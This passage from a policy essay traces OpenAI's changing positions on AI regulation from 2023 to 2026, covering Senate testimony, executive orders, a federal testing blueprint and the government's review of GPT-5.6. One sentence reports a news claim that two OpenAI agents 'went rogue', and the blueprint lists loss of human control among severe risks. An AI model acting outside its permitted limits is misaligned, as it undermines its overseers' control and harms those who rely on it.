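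OpenAI's audience better explains the omission. The company was writing to an administration that had just called existing AI policies barriers to innovation, and a request for a licensing agency would have failed. Leaving it out may therefore reflect tactics more than belief. But OpenAI also warned, in its public summary of the submission, that "layers of laws and bureaucracy" could keep people from the benefits of AI, and mentioned them alongside the threat from autocratic governments (OpenAI, 2025).

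In June 2023, OpenAI had supported voluntary commitments as a stopgap until new laws took full effect. In March 2025, it proposed voluntary cooperation with no binding safety law to follow. This is a reversal on licensing, even allowing for the change of government.

The charge is harder to prove for the 2023 order itself. OpenAI had never publicly asked for the order's reporting requirement and did not attack it in 2025. But when it advised the White House on what should follow the order, it did not ask for mandatory reporting to return.

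## What OpenAI told Congress and the public from May 2025 to late 2026

Eight weeks after OpenAI asked the White House for a purely voluntary arrangement, Altman told a Senate committee that a European-style system of government approval for AI would be "disastrous". In 2026 the company moved back toward supporting binding rules. In June it proposed that a federal body test the most capable models before release, without the power to block them from being released, and by September it was asking Congress for mandatory national rules. Altman also praised one of Trump's executive orders by name, which OpenAI does not appear to have done for Biden's order in 2023.

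### The Senate hearing of May 8, 2025

Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, opened it by attacking Biden's order. According to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he said the order had "cast AI as dangerous and opaque" and inspired burdensome state bills. Altman, who spoke a few minutes later, did not mention the order. He said that Cruz's remarks had inspired him and told a story about growing up with the internet.

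Altman's two best-known remarks that day were answers to Cruz. When Cruz asked how America could stay ahead of China, Altman listed infrastructure, entrepreneurship and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Cruz then asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous."

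In his answer, Altman made no exception for the licensing agency he had proposed to another Senate committee two years earlier. The question was loaded, and someone could reject a heavy-handed system but still want a light one. He explained his answer mostly in terms of access to data, chips and infrastructure, and said little about safety tests.

Lima-Strong (2025), introducing a transcript for the website Tech Policy Press, wrote that Altman had said it would be disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. This overstates Altman's answer, because Cruz had asked about government approval. A law can require a company to test its model without letting an official block the release.

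Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, asked next whether self-regulation was sufficient. "No. I think some policy is good," Altman said, but the more he learned about how the world works, he added, the more he feared policy could go too far. This is the closest he came to explaining why he had changed his mind since 2023. He was also the only one of the four witnesses who did not simply say yes when Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set standards. "I don't think we need it," he said. "It can be helpful."

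Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*, called Altman's testimony "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance and noted that he said little about safety. Goldman also acknowledged that the hearing was about competition with China.

In its written answers after the hearing, OpenAI was warmer toward the AI Safety Institute, calling their work together a good model for a voluntary partnership. When Schatz asked whether it still maintained its voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, OpenAI did not answer directly, saying only that it "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent AI. Asked about similar commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul, it said it "remains committed to fulfilling" them. The difference may be due to careless drafting, or OpenAI may have preferred not to reaffirm a promise made to Biden.

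### Praise for the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and the next day the White House put out a page of praise for it, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*. As in 2023, OpenAI was not among those quoted. Its absence means little, because the page quotes Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and xAI but also leaves out Microsoft and Google. Aaron Levie of Box, who had called Biden's order the "gold standard", appears again and calls Trump's plan "quite strong".

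OpenAI responded to the plan in a letter to OSTP on October 27. Lehane (2025) wrote that the company was "pleased to see" the plan recognize how critical AI was to national interests and how much it depended on chips, data, talent and energy. Much of the 11-page letter is about electricity. Lehane wanted the United States to build 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year. He said it had added 51 gigawatts in 2024, when China added 429.

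On safety, Lehane repeated the March offer to work voluntarily with CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, in exchange for protection from state laws. OpenAI was still not asking for a binding federal safety rule. Lehane wrote that federal regulations "should not outpace consensus-based standards", and that any new ones should include expiry dates and safe harbors, which shield companies that follow recognized standards.

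### The order of June 2, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This raised alarm about hacking, and on June 2 Trump signed another executive order on AI. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the order set up a framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A leaked draft had set the period at 90 days. Officials would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered.

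Taking part was voluntary under the order. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". CSIS doubted the order would change much in practice, because OpenAI and its main competitors had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

Altman wrote on X, "The new EO gets the balance right," according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* reports that the company also said it would comply and let the government assess its models before release. George Osborne, OpenAI's "head of countries", told CNBC it was "quite right" that democratic governments should have a big role in how people use the technology.

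In October 2023 an OpenAI spokesperson thanked Biden's administration for its leadership, in a sentence that did not name his order or promise anything. In June 2026 the chief executive named Trump's order and approved of its terms, and the company pledged to take part. The usual description of OpenAI's reaction to Biden's order, as an endorsement with a pledge to help, fits its reaction to Trump's much better.

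Endorsing Trump's order in 2026 also committed OpenAI to less. Biden's order would have required OpenAI to report on its next generation of models, whereas Trump's allowed it to decline and ruled out the kind of licensing that Altman had once proposed.

### The blueprint for a federal law

On the day of Trump's order, OpenAI published a nine-page proposal for Congress that asked for considerably more. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company wrote that the world "needs more than voluntary commitments". Four kinds of examination would become compulsory:

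- developers would test their own models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI;
- CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had the expertise and capacity;
- outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine developers above a capability threshold, including powerful models in use only inside the company;
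- an independent auditor would check each large developer's compliance every year.

This was stricter than the 2023 order, whose interim rule covered only the red-team tests a company had chosen to run. It also brought back the independent audits from Altman's 2023 testimony. OpenAI still wanted federal law to override state laws on the same risks, but now in return for binding federal duties. Lehane had asked for safe harbors in October, but OpenAI now wrote that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors".

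The blueprint differed from Trump's order on who should do the testing. The White House had put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of evaluating risks, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI wanted CAISI to lead and the national security agencies to lend it people and data, though the blueprint did not name the NSA. Lehane told Politico that CAISI had the "sophisticated testing" the job needed and that OpenAI and Anthropic already worked closely with it. He also worried that companies would not know how capable a model had to be before the NSA would scrutinize it.

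OpenAI proposed that developers publish CAISI's findings and their own responses. This is another argument for a civilian body, because publication would be harder if an intelligence agency did the work in secret. Any company would also rather face an examiner it already knows.

### Required testing and required approval

OpenAI wrote that CAISI's role should be to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI found that a new model gave real help to people trying to make a biological weapon, the blueprint would require the developer to publish the finding and say what it had done about it, but the developer could still release the model unchanged. Under an approval system, the release would be illegal until the agency was satisfied.

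The two systems also differ when the agency is slow. A model that needs approval stays off the market until an official acts. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have a deadline set by law, and a developer could "deploy without penalty" if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment. An underfunded agency would therefore delay every release under an approval system but none under the blueprint, so OpenAI's plan depends on the additional CAISI funding it requested.

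| | Must the developer take part? | Who tests the model? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | Yes, by reporting | The developer | No |
| Trump's June 2026 order | No | Federal agencies | No |
| OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint | Yes | The developer, CAISI and outside assessors | No, but the developer must wait for the evaluation or the deadline |
| Altman's 2023 licensing proposal | Yes | Independent experts, against standards set by an agency | Yes |

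OpenAI's case against a blocking power is rather thin. The company warned against relying on "a single institutional gatekeeper" and wanted to protect iterative deployment, in which a company releases successive versions and learns from their use. It also stressed that CAISI first had to build skill and credibility. The risk that a young agency would make bad decisions is as good a reason for a narrow or delayed blocking power as for none.

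The position also fits badly with the same document's principle that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". A developer that makes the final decision on its own release decides part of that pace alone. OpenAI can answer that Congress would write the rules and that a reckless developer would remain liable for severe harm. This answer is reasonable for damage a court can compensate, but much weaker for a catastrophe.

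Altman made the same case in Washington that week. He urged Congress to reject mandatory approval and to pay for more scientists at the Commerce Department, according to people familiar with his message cited in The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. The article describes the visit as an effort to keep testing voluntary, but OpenAI had just asked Congress in the blueprint to make testing compulsory.

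### GPT-5.6 and the government's list

Within four weeks OpenAI accepted something close to an approval system for its own product. On June 26 it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers at the administration's request. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear these customers first, with OpenAI sending names and officials giving feedback. Quartz (2026) notes that this went beyond the voluntary review in Trump's order.

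OpenAI presented the step as its own choice, but refusing would have been risky. The Commerce Department had used export controls that month to force Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its best models. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend against cyberattacks.

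CAISI tested the models, and the administration then gave what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls a green light. OpenAI released the models publicly on July 9. Altman told CNBC that day that the company had made "many changes" during the talks, but he didn't say what they were. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that he thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called what the government was doing "a backdoor licensing regime".

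Lehane took up the complaint about process the following week in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), writing that neither "an undefined federal process" nor a patchwork of state laws would produce a coherent system. He called a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan "a productive step forward". He also described CAISI as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump", giving Biden credit that his October letter did not.

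### From July to the autumn

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Altman visited Congress the next day.

Accounts differ on how far Altman's support for legislation went when he spoke in Washington. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports, without quoting him, that he supported legislation to slow AI development and that OpenAI had changed its approach after two of its AI agents "went rogue". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, citing Bloomberg, reports that he told reporters he was "certainly" supportive of federal legislation but had not discussed specific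 proposals. The PYMNTS account is milder, and it is safer to rely on because it quotes him.

OpenAI became more insistent in September. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the company's requests as testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". That last phrase, from a single news report, is too little to establish whether OpenAI wanted models to have to pass the evaluations, which would be similar to its 2023 proposal, or only to undergo them, which was its position in June.

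The company also backed specific efforts in Congress. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) describes OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, where Altman had testified the year before. A top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan to require outside safety reviews of AI companies' technology, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

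By September 15, 2026, Altman was promising to slow down without a law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*, reports that he distinguished pacing from stopping and named two ways AI could go very badly. Sixteen months earlier, he had asked the Senate for regulation that would not slow the industry down. OpenAI could reverse a voluntary slowdown, however, and in June it had argued that no single lab should make such decisions.

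OpenAI again let the government review its next major model, Astra, before release. Altman told Axios that the process was voluntary but that "we of course did it." The White House did not plan to publish the framework for these reviews, so outsiders could not judge whether it was understandable and fair, the standard Altman had set. Altman also said he had expected Congress to create a "basic framework" after his 2023 testimony.

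### Whom the proposals would serve

Critics still called OpenAI's support for regulation self-serving. OpenAI replied in the blueprint that mandatory evaluations should apply only to the most capable systems, and that a law should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". This answers the criticism well for start-ups that build on other companies' models, but less well for a company about to catch up with OpenAI, which would have to pay for audits and assessments that OpenAI could afford more easily.

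Other critics thought the rules OpenAI favored were too weak. Representative Don Beyer called the order Altman had praised "underwhelming policy", and CSIS saw the order's softened terms as further evidence of technology executives' hold over the White House. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, was somewhat encouraged that the company had warned about recursive self-improvement but thought it was "not exactly leveling with you about the full scope of the problem".

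Altman described OpenAI to Axios as "the pragmatic centrists", and criticized both blind optimism and "doomerism" in pursuit of power. OpenAI answered the charge of weakness more usefully in the blueprint, where it wrote that CAISI should be able to "take on new responsibilities" as risks became clearer. Those responsibilities could in principle include the power to block a release, which Altman was asking Congress to reject that same week.
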